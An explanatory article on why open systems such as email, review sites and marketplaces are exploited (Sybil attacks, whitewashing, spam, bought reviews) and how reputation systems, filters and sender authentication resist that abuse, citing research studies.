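# Why open systems keep being exploited, and how they can be designed to resist abuse

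## What makes a system open, and what counts as exploiting it?

An open system is one that accepts contributions from people its operator has not vetted. The contributions can be messages, reviews, votes, edits, or reports about other people's conduct. An email inbox is open because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Other examples are a review site that averages diners' ratings of restaurants into a score, and a discussion forum whose members post and vote one another's posts up or down.

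Vetting everyone first would remove most of the benefit of an open system. Jian and MacKie-Mason, in *Incentive-Centered Design for User-Contributed Content*, note that Wikipedia draws on millions of volunteers. Many volunteers in such systems contribute only once or rarely, and hiring them under contract would cost far more than their contributions are worth. But the same openness makes email and product reviews what Jian and MacKie-Mason call open-access publishing platforms, and some people want to publish things the operator never asked for. For example, a publisher can post an advertisement in the form of a book review. This is abuse, or exploitation, which means using a system's permitted actions for gain in a way that defeats the system's purpose. An attacker is any person or program that does this, whatever the motive.

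Exploiting an open system is different from breaking into one. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn for a Stanford course, separates the two by asking whether anyone has violated a technical control. A hacker who extracts private data from a social network's database has violated one, but someone who sends a threatening message has not, because the network stores the message accurately and delivers it to the right person. One of the book's examples is the Russian Internet Research Agency, which ran hundreds of fake accounts on Facebook around the 2016 US election and spent about $100,000 on advertisements there. Hackers played a part elsewhere in the Russian campaign, but on Facebook the agency's staff used the site the way its engineers had designed it. "Permitted" therefore means only that the software allows an action, even though the terms of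 service may forbid it.

Engineers can often stop hackers by fixing the flaw they used, but abusers use the same features as everyone else. Stamos writes in the lecture slides *How do Tech Companies Work* that "Surfaces are for users and abusers", where a surface is any entry point through which people interact with a system. For example, removing the box for writing reviews would stop both fake and honest reviews.

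Many operators respond with a reputation system, which collects reports on past behaviour and turns them into scores that guide others. The simplest kind adds up the reports, counting each good one as +1 and each bad one as −1. ENISA's *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a position paper from the European Union's network security agency, describes this as soft security, which lets strangers in and allows them to act until they misbehave. Hard security, such as a password, keeps strangers out but offers no further protection once somebody gets past it. Because the score in a reputation system becomes valuable in itself, people attack it.

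### The recurring attacks

Two lists of these attacks have served as reference points. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) sorts them into five classes by the attacker's goal, while ENISA names fifteen threats. The lists overlap a good deal, partly because some entries describe a goal (a better score) and others describe a means (many accounts), so a single attack can fit several entries.

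In a *Sybil attack*, one actor controls many accounts that appear to belong to different people. For example, a restaurant owner might open twenty accounts and use each to write a glowing review of their own restaurant. The name comes from a book about a woman with multiple personality disorder.

*Whitewashing* means dropping an account with a bad record and starting again under a new one, as when a seller with forty complaints reopens the next day under another name. Scoring models assume that identities are long-lived, as Such (2013) points out in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*. Whitewashing breaks that assumption, because last year's ratings no longer follow the person who earned them. How much the attacker gains depends on how the system treats newcomers. If the score counts only complaints, a new account looks as good as one with ten years of decent conduct.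 If newcomers start with no trust and have to earn it, the attacker gains less, but honest newcomers have to earn it too, and some of them may give up.

*Collusion* is coordination between separate participants to raise or lower a score together. For example, ten forum members might agree to vote up each other's posts. Checking identities does not expose them, because all ten are real people. Requiring proof of a genuine transaction may not help either, because, as Hoffman and colleagues explain, colluders can trade with one another and produce real receipts. An operator can look for groups that deal almost exclusively among themselves, but no known method finds such groups in a large network quickly in every case, so practical systems rely on rules of thumb.

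An attacker can use many accounts, or many friends, to raise their own score (*self-promotion*) or lower a rival's (*slander*), as when a hotel posts one-star reviews of the hotel across the road. Sometimes the threat is enough. ENISA cites a November 2004 survey on eBay feedback in which 38% of respondents reported retaliatory feedback in the previous six months, attempts to extort them with the threat of bad feedback, or both. Designers must also decide how many bad reports it takes to lower a score substantially. If a few are enough, a small group can ruin an honest seller, but requiring many lets a dishonest seller cheat for longer. Hoffman and colleagues treat this as a trade-off inherent in any scoring formula that accepts negative reports. A formula that refuses them leaves honest users unable to mark down someone who is promoting himself.

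An attacker can also build a reputation honestly and then use it to cheat. A seller delivers fifty phone cases on time, takes payment for an expensive laptop, and ships nothing. The seller's good record outweighs the fraud for a while, especially if the formula gives a phone case the same weight as a laptop. Weighting each rating by the value of the sale corrects that, though ENISA warns that it also gives honest people less reason to make small transactions. Groups can cheat this way repeatedly in what researchers call an oscillation attack. One team behaves well and props up the scores of another team that is cheating, and the two swap roles when the cheating team's reputation runs out.

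*Flooding* works through volume, such as a stream of forum posts that pushes everyone else's off the front page. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, describe a market version. Two unknown sellers offer the same product and the buyer picks a listing at random, so each seller has an even chance of the sale. If one of them lists the product through nine accounts, his chance rises to nine in ten. He may crowd out his rival this way even if he delivers every order faithfully, so abuse does not always involve a cheated customer.

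Kerr and Cohen also measured the profit from several of these attacks. They simulated a marketplace with 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers who cheated at random half the time, and 250 who followed a plan. Each run used one of five published reputation systems. In Tran and Cohen's, buyers rely only on their own experience. The Beta Reputation System and TRAVOS pool reports from many buyers, while Yu and Singh's system uses reports from a buyer's neighbours in a network. Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own design, requires sellers to stake units of trust on every sale. An honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit, while a cheat, who shipped nothing, kept all of it. The figures give the attacker's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so a figure above 100 means the attacker earned more.

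| Reputation system | Cheating at random | Whitewashing | Honest on small sales, cheating on large | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 5,573 | 146 | 332 |
| Beta | 63 | 229 | 126 | 307 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 310 | 225 | 318 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 263 | 200 | 492 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 292 | 35 | 521 |

Designers had usually tested their systems against sellers who cheat at random. Four of the five systems pass that test, but all five fail against whitewashing. Basic Trunits holds up best against sellers who cheat at random or only on large sales. It fails against whitewashing because it gives every newcomer a starting stock of trust, and a whitewasher can rejoin as a newcomer as often as he likes.

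Some of the simulation's assumptions favored attackers, and others favored the reputation systems. Planned attackers made up a third of all sellers and could open new accounts for free, whereas eBay, for one, has charged sellers an entry fee. But every buyer reported truthfully and no sellers colluded, which is close to ideal for a reputation system. The results show that ordinary sales and new accounts can be enough to defeat these designs, though they don't measure how much cheating happens in real markets.

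### Why unrelated systems suffer the same attacks

Spam filters, online markets and file-sharing networks have little in common technically, but ENISA found that they faced much the same threats and often had much the same remedies. The most likely explanation is that they share a few economic features.

Setting up an email address or a forum account takes minutes, so an attacker can have many, and losing one is no great punishment. The system's output also influences where other people direct their attention or money. Hoffman and colleagues cite research showing that sellers with a good reputation can charge more for the same goods, so a good score is worth money. And the operator cannot see who is behind an account. Jian and MacKie-Mason call this a problem of hidden information, because spammers know what they are from the start, while the operator and the readers find out only after they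 have spent time on the spam. If the operator could tell beforehand, it would refuse them entry.

They add that the spammer gains at other people's expense, much as a factory does when it pollutes a river. The advertiser gets the sales, while recipients have to delete the messages. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people who have no say in the action and receive no payment for it.

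Because the output is valuable, people have a reason to manipulate a score once it is in use, so its accuracy in a trial is a poor guide to its later accuracy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for changing it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about British monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once officials relied on them for control. Similarly, the number of links to a web page was informative as long as people made links to help their readers. When a high place in search results began to bring in customers, people started making links to raise the count. Restaurant ratings have the same weakness, because a restaurant can raise its average by posting fake reviews from twenty accounts in an evening, which takes much less work than improving the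 cooking.

Designers also need to assume something about what attackers know. Cryptographers have a standard principle, which goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote on military ciphers in 1883, that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to open systems, this means designers should assume that attackers know the rules by which the system ranks, scores and blocks. ENISA likewise advises operators to publish their scoring formulas, so that as many researchers as possible can look for flaws, rather than rely on obscurity.

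In Kerr and Cohen's marketplace, attackers did not need to know which reputation system was running. Each opened several accounts and ran a different attack through each one. Failed attacks left an idle account behind, at no cost, while successful ones drew in business. These sellers earned between 288% and 6,765% of an honest seller's profit, with flooding excluded because it would have swamped the other results. The analogy with ciphers is still loose, because a review site has no close equivalent of a cipher's secret key. Kerckhoffs' principle is best treated as a cautious assumption about what attackers know, and some secrecy might still help at the margin.

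### Two kinds of error, and a realistic aim

Any defence that sorts contributions will make mistakes. A false positive is an honest contribution or account that the defence wrongly blocks, such as a job offer that lands in the spam folder. A false negative is an abusive one that gets through. *Precision* is the share of blocked items that really were abusive, and *recall* is the share of abusive items that the defence caught. *Design for Trust and Safety* (2023), a set of lecture notes, gives the standard formulas, in which TP stands for true positives (abusive items correctly blocked), FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

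precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 are abusive. A filter catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,900 honest posts, or 99 posts. Its recall is 90%, and it classifies nearly 99% of all posts correctly. But more than half of the 189 posts it blocks are honest, so its precision is 48%. Precision falls further as abuse becomes rarer, and a small error rate can still mean that most of the people blocked did nothing wrong.

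Blocking less lets more abuse through, and the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For email, ENISA recommends putting more weight on avoiding false positives, which are real messages blocked as spam. Losing a real message usually does more harm than having to delete one more advertisement.

An operator cannot expect to eliminate abuse. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system generally cannot rule out fake accounts, and any check strict enough to stop every attacker would also turn away many of the contributors who make the system valuable. A more modest aim is to make abuse unprofitable. Jian and MacKie-Mason argue that spammers keep sending for as long as the benefits exceed the costs. A filter or fee works to the extent that it makes the costs exceed the benefits without deterring good contributors too. ENISA likewise reasons that a penalty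 must generally outweigh what a cheat could gain.

This works less well on attackers who do not want money. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish selfish attackers, who manipulate scores for their own benefit, from malicious ones, who want to hurt somebody else or stop the system from working. A malicious attacker may carry on at a loss, but the operator can still try to keep the damage tolerable. Operators settle for that with profit-seekers too. Amazon removes disguised advertisements when it finds them, but authors and their friends have kept posting flattering reviews of the authors' books, and Jian and MacKie-Mason infer that the company has decided catching them all would cost more than it is willing to pay.

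## How did email survive when most of it was spam?

Email is one of the oldest open systems still in wide use, and for years most of its traffic was abuse. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) reports that 88% of the world's email in 2010 was spam, meaning bulk messages that the recipients never asked for. People kept using email because their providers stopped most of the spam before anyone saw it. Providers took about two decades to reach that point, and spammers found at least a partial way around each new defence.

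### A protocol without authentication

Mail servers pass messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. The sending server connects to the recipient's server, gives a return address and the recipient's address, and transmits the message. The message also contains a "From" line, which is what the reader sees. The original protocol had no step for checking the return address or the From line, so anyone could send a message that appeared to come from a bank. This mattered little while most users worked at universities and research laboratories, where colleagues could usually trace a sender who misbehaved.

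Sending a message to thousands of people also cost almost nothing. In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two immigration lawyers in Arizona, posted an advertisement for help with the US green card lottery to thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, whatever the groups were about. Angry readers sent so many complaints that they overloaded the lawyers' internet provider, which closed the account. But the couple said the advertisement had brought them plenty of clients, and other advertisers soon did the same by email.

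### Filtering the text

The first filters looked for particular words, so a provider might block every message containing "Viagra". Spammers responded by writing "V1agra" or putting the text inside a picture, and the filter still blocked legitimate messages from doctors and pharmacists.

Around the turn of the century, programmers turned to statistical filters, which learn from messages that people have already sorted into spam and honest mail. The filter starts with the odds that any message is spam, and multiplies them by a ratio for each word it finds:

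odds of spam = starting odds × (share of spam containing word 1 / share of honest mail containing word 1) × (the same ratio for word 2) × ...

Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the starting odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1. If "mortgage" appears in 5% of spam and 0.5% of honest mail, it multiplies the odds by 10. If "Thursday" appears in 1% of spam and 8% of honest mail, it divides them by 8. A message with both words has odds of 1.25 to 1, or a 56% chance of being spam. Most providers would deliver it, because they block mail only when the probability is much higher. This method is called "naive" Bayes because it treats each word as independent evidence, although words such as "mortgage" and "loan" tend to appear together.

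A statistical filter is harder to evade than a word list, because no single word decides the result. But spammers could use spellings the filter had never seen, or add ordinary words to make a message look less like spam. Providers then had to retrain the filter on the new messages, and a spam campaign could get many messages through until they did. To filter by text, the provider also has to receive and analyse every message in full, which uses a lot of bandwidth and computing power when most of them are spam.

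### Blocking the address

A spammer can easily forge a return address, but forging the numerical internet address of the sending computer is much harder. SMTP is a two-way exchange, and it fails if the receiving server's replies go to another machine. From the late 1990s, administrators therefore shared blocklists of internet addresses that had sent spam. The receiving server looks up the connecting computer's address as soon as a connection opens, and can refuse the message before the sender transmits it.

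Blocklists stopped most spam when the problem was at its worst. Rao and Reiley report that in 2011 Yahoo rejected 80% of mail based on the sender's address. As a rough illustration, suppose 88 of 100 incoming messages are spam. If the provider refuses 80 by address, and all of those are spam, its text filter has to sort only the remaining 20, of which 12 are legitimate.

Blocklists are weak because an internet address does not identify a person. Many customers of a hosting company may share one address, so blocking a single spammer can block all of them. Spammers also kept finding addresses with clean records. At first they used open relays, servers that forwarded mail for strangers, which was a common courtesy on the early internet. When blocklists began to include open relays, most administrators closed theirs so that their own users' mail would get through.

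Spammers then turned to botnets, which are networks of infected computers that one operator controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Each machine sends its share of the spam from an address with no history of abuse. Once those addresses are blocklisted, the operator moves on to other machines, which is whitewashing with other people's identities. In response, blocklist maintainers added whole ranges of household addresses, since home computers normally send mail through their internet provider's server. Many providers also stopped home connections from sending mail directly.

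Companies and police also went after the botnets. By this time spamming had become a specialised industry, in which merchants supplied the goods, advertisers ran the campaigns and botnet operators delivered the messages. A few large botnets sent much of the spam, and each depended on a small number of control servers. When Microsoft and US marshals seized the servers behind a botnet called Rustock in March 2011, spam fell by about a third. Takedowns don't remove the demand for spam, and Rao and Reiley caution that proposals to end spam may overlook how well spammers adapt.

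### Hiding among honest users

Blocking by address fails when spam comes from a server that millions of honest people also use. A provider that refused all mail from Yahoo or Gmail would lose far more than it gained, so spammers wrote programs that opened free accounts there in bulk. The mail companies added sign-up puzzles meant to be hard for programs to solve, and limited how many messages a new account could send.

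Email providers also asked their users for help. When someone marks a message as spam, the provider can use that vote to filter the same message out of other people's inboxes. Users can also mark legitimate mail in the spam folder as "not spam". But a spammer with thousands of accounts could send a campaign to them as well as to the real targets, and have each account vote "not spam". This is a Sybil attack on the voting system, and it could get the campaign into real users' inboxes.

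In Rao and Reiley's figures, 63% of "not spam" votes came from users who had never voted "spam". This is odd, because a real person is more likely to notice spam in the inbox than to search the spam folder for lost mail. Some of these voters were probably honest people who had only ever rescued a message, so 63% is not a measure of fraud. But investigators also found 1.1 million sleeper accounts that spammers held in reserve for this kind of voting. A provider can respond by giving more weight to users whose past votes have proved accurate. Spammers then have to make each account behave like a real user for some time before its votes count, which makes the attack more expensive but still possible.

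### Proving which domain sent a message

None of these defences filled the original gap in SMTP, which let anyone put any name on a message. Engineers filled it gradually from the mid-2000s on with three standards that work together. All three let the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publish information that receiving servers can look up.

*SPF* (Sender Policy Framework) is a published list of the internet addresses that may send mail for a domain. The receiving server checks whether the connecting computer is on the list for the domain in the return address.

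*DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature that the sending server computes from the message with a secret key. The receiving server checks it using a public key that the domain's owner publishes. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's secret key signed the message and that the signed parts have not changed since.

Neither check involves the From line that the reader sees. A fraudster could register a domain, pass both checks for it, and still put a bank's address in the From line. *DMARC* (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes that gap by requiring a match:

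DMARC passes if SPF passes for a domain that matches the From line, or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the From line.

The domain's owner can also publish a preference for how receivers should handle mail that fails, such as rejecting it, but each receiver makes its own decision. This discretion is useful because legitimate mail sometimes fails too. A forwarded message arrives from a computer that is not on the original domain's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer can invalidate the DKIM signature.

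A pass shows that the message came from the domain it names, but not that the domain's owner is honest or is who the reader thinks. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, published the current version of the standard, *RFC 9989*, in May 2026. It excludes two common tricks from its scope: registering a domain that looks like a familiar one, and putting a misleading name next to the address.

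Recent phishing messages, which impersonate someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money, have passed checks meant to authenticate the sender. *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review June 2026* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a fake purchase order that passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it came from what was probably a real company's hijacked Microsoft account. The September edition, *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), describes a message that posed as a Romanian bank and carried a valid signature from an unrelated domain.

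Authentication is still useful because it lets a provider tie a sender's reputation to a domain, which works better than tying it to an internet address. The reputation follows the sender from one server to another and isn't shared with other senders on the same server. But it is of little use unless most honest senders authenticate their mail, because otherwise a provider can't treat missing authentication as a bad sign.

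In February 2024 Google and Yahoo used their size to impose new requirements on people who send email to their users. Every sender to Gmail now needs SPF or DKIM, and Google requires anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Marketing messages must include a one-click way to unsubscribe, and Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* gives senders two days to act on each request. Bulk mail that lacks a DKIM signature or a DMARC record is delivered at a reduced rate, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Yahoo's rules are similar but don't define "bulk".

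Spammers can meet the technical requirements as easily as anyone else, but they have more trouble with the limit on complaints. GMass, a company that sells software for bulk mailing, summarises Google's rule as keeping complaints below 0.1% and never reaching 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages, 0.3% is 15 people pressing the "spam" button. Because the sender has had to authenticate, those complaints count against its own domain. It can buy another domain, but a new one has no good record.

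### How well filters work in 2026

The best public evidence comes from Virus Bulletin, a British company that tests security products and has tested spam filters since 2009. For the June 2026 review, Răileanu and Luca sent 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones through eleven filters in real time over 16 days in May. Nine commercial filters caught nearly all the spam. Rspamd, a free open-source filter, did much worse, and its paid version performed between the two.

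| Filter | Spam caught | Phishing and malware links caught | Honest messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine commercial filters | 99.385% to 99.988% | 99.52% to 99.99% | 0 |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.960% | 94.14% | 2 |
| Rspamd | 68.013% | 54.81% | 39 |

The test ranks filters by the percentage of spam they catch minus five times the percentage of legitimate mail they block. This gives false positives more weight, as ENISA recommended for email. Newsletters also count, but at a lower weight. Rspamd's score falls to 51.6 on this measure.

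Filters already had high catch rates in 2016, when one that was not the best in its test caught 99.95% of spam in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016). Each test uses different spam, so the figures don't show whether filters have improved in absolute terms, but the leading ones have kept up with a decade of changes in spam. Rspamd has been less consistent, catching 91.0% in Virus Bulletin's June 2025 *VBSpam email security comparative review* and 68.0% a year later.

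The false-positive results are weaker evidence than they look. A filter that blocks none of 1,177 legitimate messages could still have a true error rate of about one message in 400 (0.25%), which a busy office would notice. One commercial filter that had no false positives in June 2026 blocked 0.38% of legitimate mail in Virus Bulletin's December 2025 *VBSpam email security comparative review*. Makers also choose whether to have their results published, and the results for half of the products in the June test were kept private, so the published products may be better than average.

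Most people's mail goes through filters that don't appear in these rankings. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026), a test of add-ons for Microsoft 365, gives limited data on one of them. Microsoft's own filter let through 131 of 93,734 messages from the spam feeds and 4 of 9,725 phishing messages. Virus Bulletin warns against generalising from these numbers because they depend on its account configuration and its mix of samples.

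Spammers have adopted language models, the AI programs that power chatbots. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails. They calibrated their detection tools on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when people wrote nearly all of them. They estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51% of spam, but only about 14% of scams in which the sender poses as someone like a manager or a supplier to obtain a payment. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to correct their spelling and grammar, and had not changed their strategies.

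All of these emails came from Barracuda's own detections, so the study doesn't show how much machine-written mail got past the filters. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) also notes that most of the recipients lived in countries where English is widely spoken. Still, given the catch rates in 2026, better prose does not seem to have helped bulk spam much, probably because filters now rely heavily on things other than wording. A well-written advertisement still has to come from some address and link to some website, and if thousands of people receive it, some will complain.

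Phishing emails written for one person can draw more clicks than generic ones. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 staff at a German university as part of its security training. About 3.9% of recipients clicked the link in a generic message, compared with 10.0% for messages that a language model had tailored using public information about the recipient, at a cost of about $0.03 each. The rate was 24.2% when an expert spent seven minutes on each message, though only 99 of those messages arrived.

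Personalisation probably accounts for only part of the threefold difference between the first two click rates, because the personalised messages went only to staff with information about them online, while most of the generic messages went to staff without any. In small control groups of staff who did have public information, generic messages had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%. However, the university had warned everyone that a test was coming, and the researchers used small models that ran on their own hardware, so a real attacker with a current model might get a click rate above 10%.

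For the click experiment, the university set its spam filter to let the messages through. When the researchers tested the filter on the attacks separately, it flagged 1 of 3,949. This was one filter at one university, and the server that sent the messages also hosted a legitimate training product, so it may have had a cleaner record than a criminal's server would. But the result fits with how filters catch bulk spam. They rely on repeated messages from the same sender or campaign, and a message written for one person gives them much less evidence. Czybik and colleagues therefore put more emphasis on limiting the damage after someone clicks, for example by requiring more than a password to log in.

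### Fewer and larger providers

Filtering works better for a provider with more users. If a company runs hundreds of millions of mailboxes, complaints from a few recipients can protect all the rest, and it sees enough mail from most senders to judge them. A company with 50 mailboxes has little data of its own, so it has to buy a filter or run a free one, and the Rspamd results suggest that a free one can be much worse.

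This is one reason email has become concentrated. Rao and Reiley report that the combined share of the three largest webmail firms rose from 55% to nearly 85% in six years. Spam gave people who ran their own mail servers a strong reason to stop, though the large services also attracted users with free storage and good search.

People who still run their own mail servers often struggle to get their mail delivered. Suppose a sports club rents a server to email its 200 members. The server's internet address may have a bad record because an earlier customer sent spam from it, or because another customer of the same hosting company is sending spam now. Even with a clean address and correct authentication, the club sends too little mail to build a good reputation, and the large providers are suspicious of unknown senders. Its messages may go to the spam folder without anyone telling the club, and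 a test with 1,177 honest messages gives little evidence of how often that happens. Newcomers to a reputation system always have this problem, but here a few companies decide how far to trust them. Anyone may still run a mail server without permission, but those companies' rules now largely determine whether its mail reaches people.

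## Who buys fake reviews and votes, and what do they get for them?

Spam mostly reaches people who don't want it, but a fake review reaches shoppers who are looking for advice and ready to spend money. If they believe it, the seller gains a sale. The reviewer gets a free product or a small payment. The buyer may be left with a bad product, and an honest competitor loses the sale.

### How a seller buys a review

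Amazon labels a review "Verified Purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there, so a seller who wants convincing fake reviews needs reviewers who will buy the product. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) describes how sellers recruited these reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On a typical day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 of these groups, with 16,000 members each on average, though some people probably belonged to several.

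The seller posts a picture of the product and some search terms. A recruit searches for those terms on Amazon, because following a direct link might alert Amazon, and buys the product at full price. The seller usually asks the recruit to wait ten days and then post a long five-star review with photos. Once the review appears, the seller refunds the price through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a cash payment, averaging $6.24.

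The refund costs the seller less than it seems to, because Amazon has already passed on the recruit's payment, minus a commission. What the seller loses is the product itself, plus tax and fees:

cost of one fake review = cost of making the product + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission) + any cash payment

He and colleagues divide this by the profit on an ordinary sale to find how many extra sales would pay for the review. They assume 6.56% sales tax, a 2.9% PayPal fee and an 8% commission. On those figures, two products that both sell for $25 come out very differently:

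| | Product that costs $15 to make | Product that costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on an ordinary sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

If the first product is cheaper to make because it is worse, its seller has more reason to buy reviews than the seller of the better product. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment and doesn't show how many sales a review brings in.

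For the same reason, Amazon sellers have little incentive to buy one-star reviews of their rivals' products. They would have to pay the rival's full price for each review, and the customers they scared away might go to another competitor.

### Hotels and restaurants

Sabotage makes more sense where posting is free and the main competitor is next door. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, looked for it in reviews of 2,931 US hotels, which they collected from TripAdvisor and Expedia in October 2011. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a stay through it in the previous six months. A fake review on Expedia therefore cost at least a night's stay and left a credit card record.

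The researchers couldn't treat every extra bad review on TripAdvisor as fake, because its users may simply be harsher. The average hotel had 3.52 stars there and 3.95 on Expedia. Instead they calculated a gap for each hotel:

gap = share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor − share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia

They then checked whether the gap was wider for hotels with another hotel within half a kilometre. If TripAdvisor's users are harsher in general, that should affect both groups equally and cancel out.

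The gap was 1.9 percentage points wider for hotels with a neighbour. It was 2.5 points narrower if a neighbouring hotel's owner had several hotels, and 1.7 points wider if a neighbour was independent of any chain. An owner of 41 hotels who fakes a review for one puts all 41 at risk, and so has more to lose than the owner of a single hotel. TripAdvisor had already punished an Irish hotel group by removing reviews from some of its hotels after an executive solicited positive reviews for a different one.

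Mayzlin and colleagues used the same method on five-star reviews to look for self-promotion. Independent hotels did better on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than chain hotels, and hotels with small owners did better than those with large ones. For an average hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, the estimates imply that an independent hotel with a small owner would have about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also imply that a hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner would have about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

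The result for positive reviews could have an innocent explanation, since TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. The negative reviews are harder to explain that way. Travellers would have to dislike a hotel because of who owns the building next door, and TripAdvisor's users would have to do so more than Expedia's. But the method only compares types of hotel, so it can't show how many reviews were fake overall.

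Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurants on Yelp, whose software had filtered out about 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious. The filter removes some genuine reviews and misses some fake ones, so 16% isn't the fraud rate, but the filtered reviews showed where suspicious activity clustered. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, cheated less. Restaurants facing more competition received more unfavourable fake reviews, as hotels had.

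These patterns could come from the filter, for example if it was stricter with little-known restaurants. Luca and Zervas therefore also looked at businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting operation, and this evidence supported their main results.

### Amazon products before and after a campaign

Research assistants working for He and colleagues joined the Facebook groups and recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. The team could then follow those products on Amazon without having to infer who was cheating.

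Few of the products were new or badly rated, and hardly any were from well-known brands. The median product had been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, though earlier campaigns may have raised some of these ratings. Sales had been falling in the weeks before recruitment began, which suggests that many sellers cheated when business was getting worse, as the restaurants on Yelp did.

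After sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20. Some of those units went to the paid reviewers, and many sellers cut prices or advertised more at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews.

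In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, which allowed the researchers to separate the effects. Sellers who happened to start recruiting around then gained few or no reviews, and the researchers used 74 of their products as a comparison group. Amazon ranks products by sales, and a lower number is better. After recruitment began, the comparison products' rank number rose by about 22% as their sales kept falling, while the other products' number fell by about 16%, an improvement. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the purge had come four weeks earlier or later, the difference between the groups disappeared. That makes a coincidence less likely, although 74 products is a small group.

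Ratings went back to their old level within two to four weeks, and sales dropped after the seller stopped recruiting reviewers. But the products kept most of their improved position in search results for at least two months, so Amazon does not seem to have punished the sellers by demoting their products.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, and most of the deleted ones had five stars. But it acted too slowly to stop the sellers from profiting. Half of the deleted reviews had been up for more than 53 days, and the average was over 100 days, while half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less.

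Some economists have argued that fake reviews could be fairly harmless. In a 2006 model, Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed that under some conditions sellers of good products gain the most from fake reviews and buy the most. Fake reviews would then work like advertising and might help a good new product get noticed.

He and his colleagues tested this by looking at what customers wrote after the campaigns ended. The share of one-star reviews rose considerably, partly because there were fewer fake five-star reviews to dilute the honest ones. But average ratings also ended up lower than they had been when recruitment began. New products did especially badly. Among those on sale for less than 60 days when their sellers started recruiting, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after the campaign ended. This is strong evidence against the idea that fake reviews mainly help good newcomers,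 at least on Amazon.

### What shoppers and honest sellers lose

For *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 10,000 people in the UK. Each participant chose one of five equally priced products, such as headphones or vacuum cleaners, on a website that resembled Amazon. Participants had a chance of receiving the product they picked, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. Which?, a British consumer organisation that funded the research, had already tested the five products and rated one a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the rest mediocre, but participants didn't see these ratings.

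When all the reviews were informative, about one participant in ten chose the Don't Buy product. Inflating its star rating raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding gushing fake reviews raised it by about 6 more, so the share roughly doubled. Clumsy fakes had similar effects, even though some of the supposed reviewers described the wrong product or admitted they had been paid.

To put a value on these mistakes, the researchers gave another 1,000 people accurate information about the products and asked what they would pay for each. By this measure, fake ratings and reviews cost shoppers about $0.12 for every dollar they spent. People who shopped online more often were more susceptible.

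The loss in a real market is probably smaller. In the experiment, one product in five had fake reviews, and it was always the worst one. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, combined data on the products from the Facebook groups with a model of how Amazon shoppers choose. They estimated a net loss to shoppers of about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price. In their model, which also allows prices to change, the median seller who bought reviews could charge $0.23 more, while the median honest seller charged $0.06 less to compete. Those discounts offset some of the harm.

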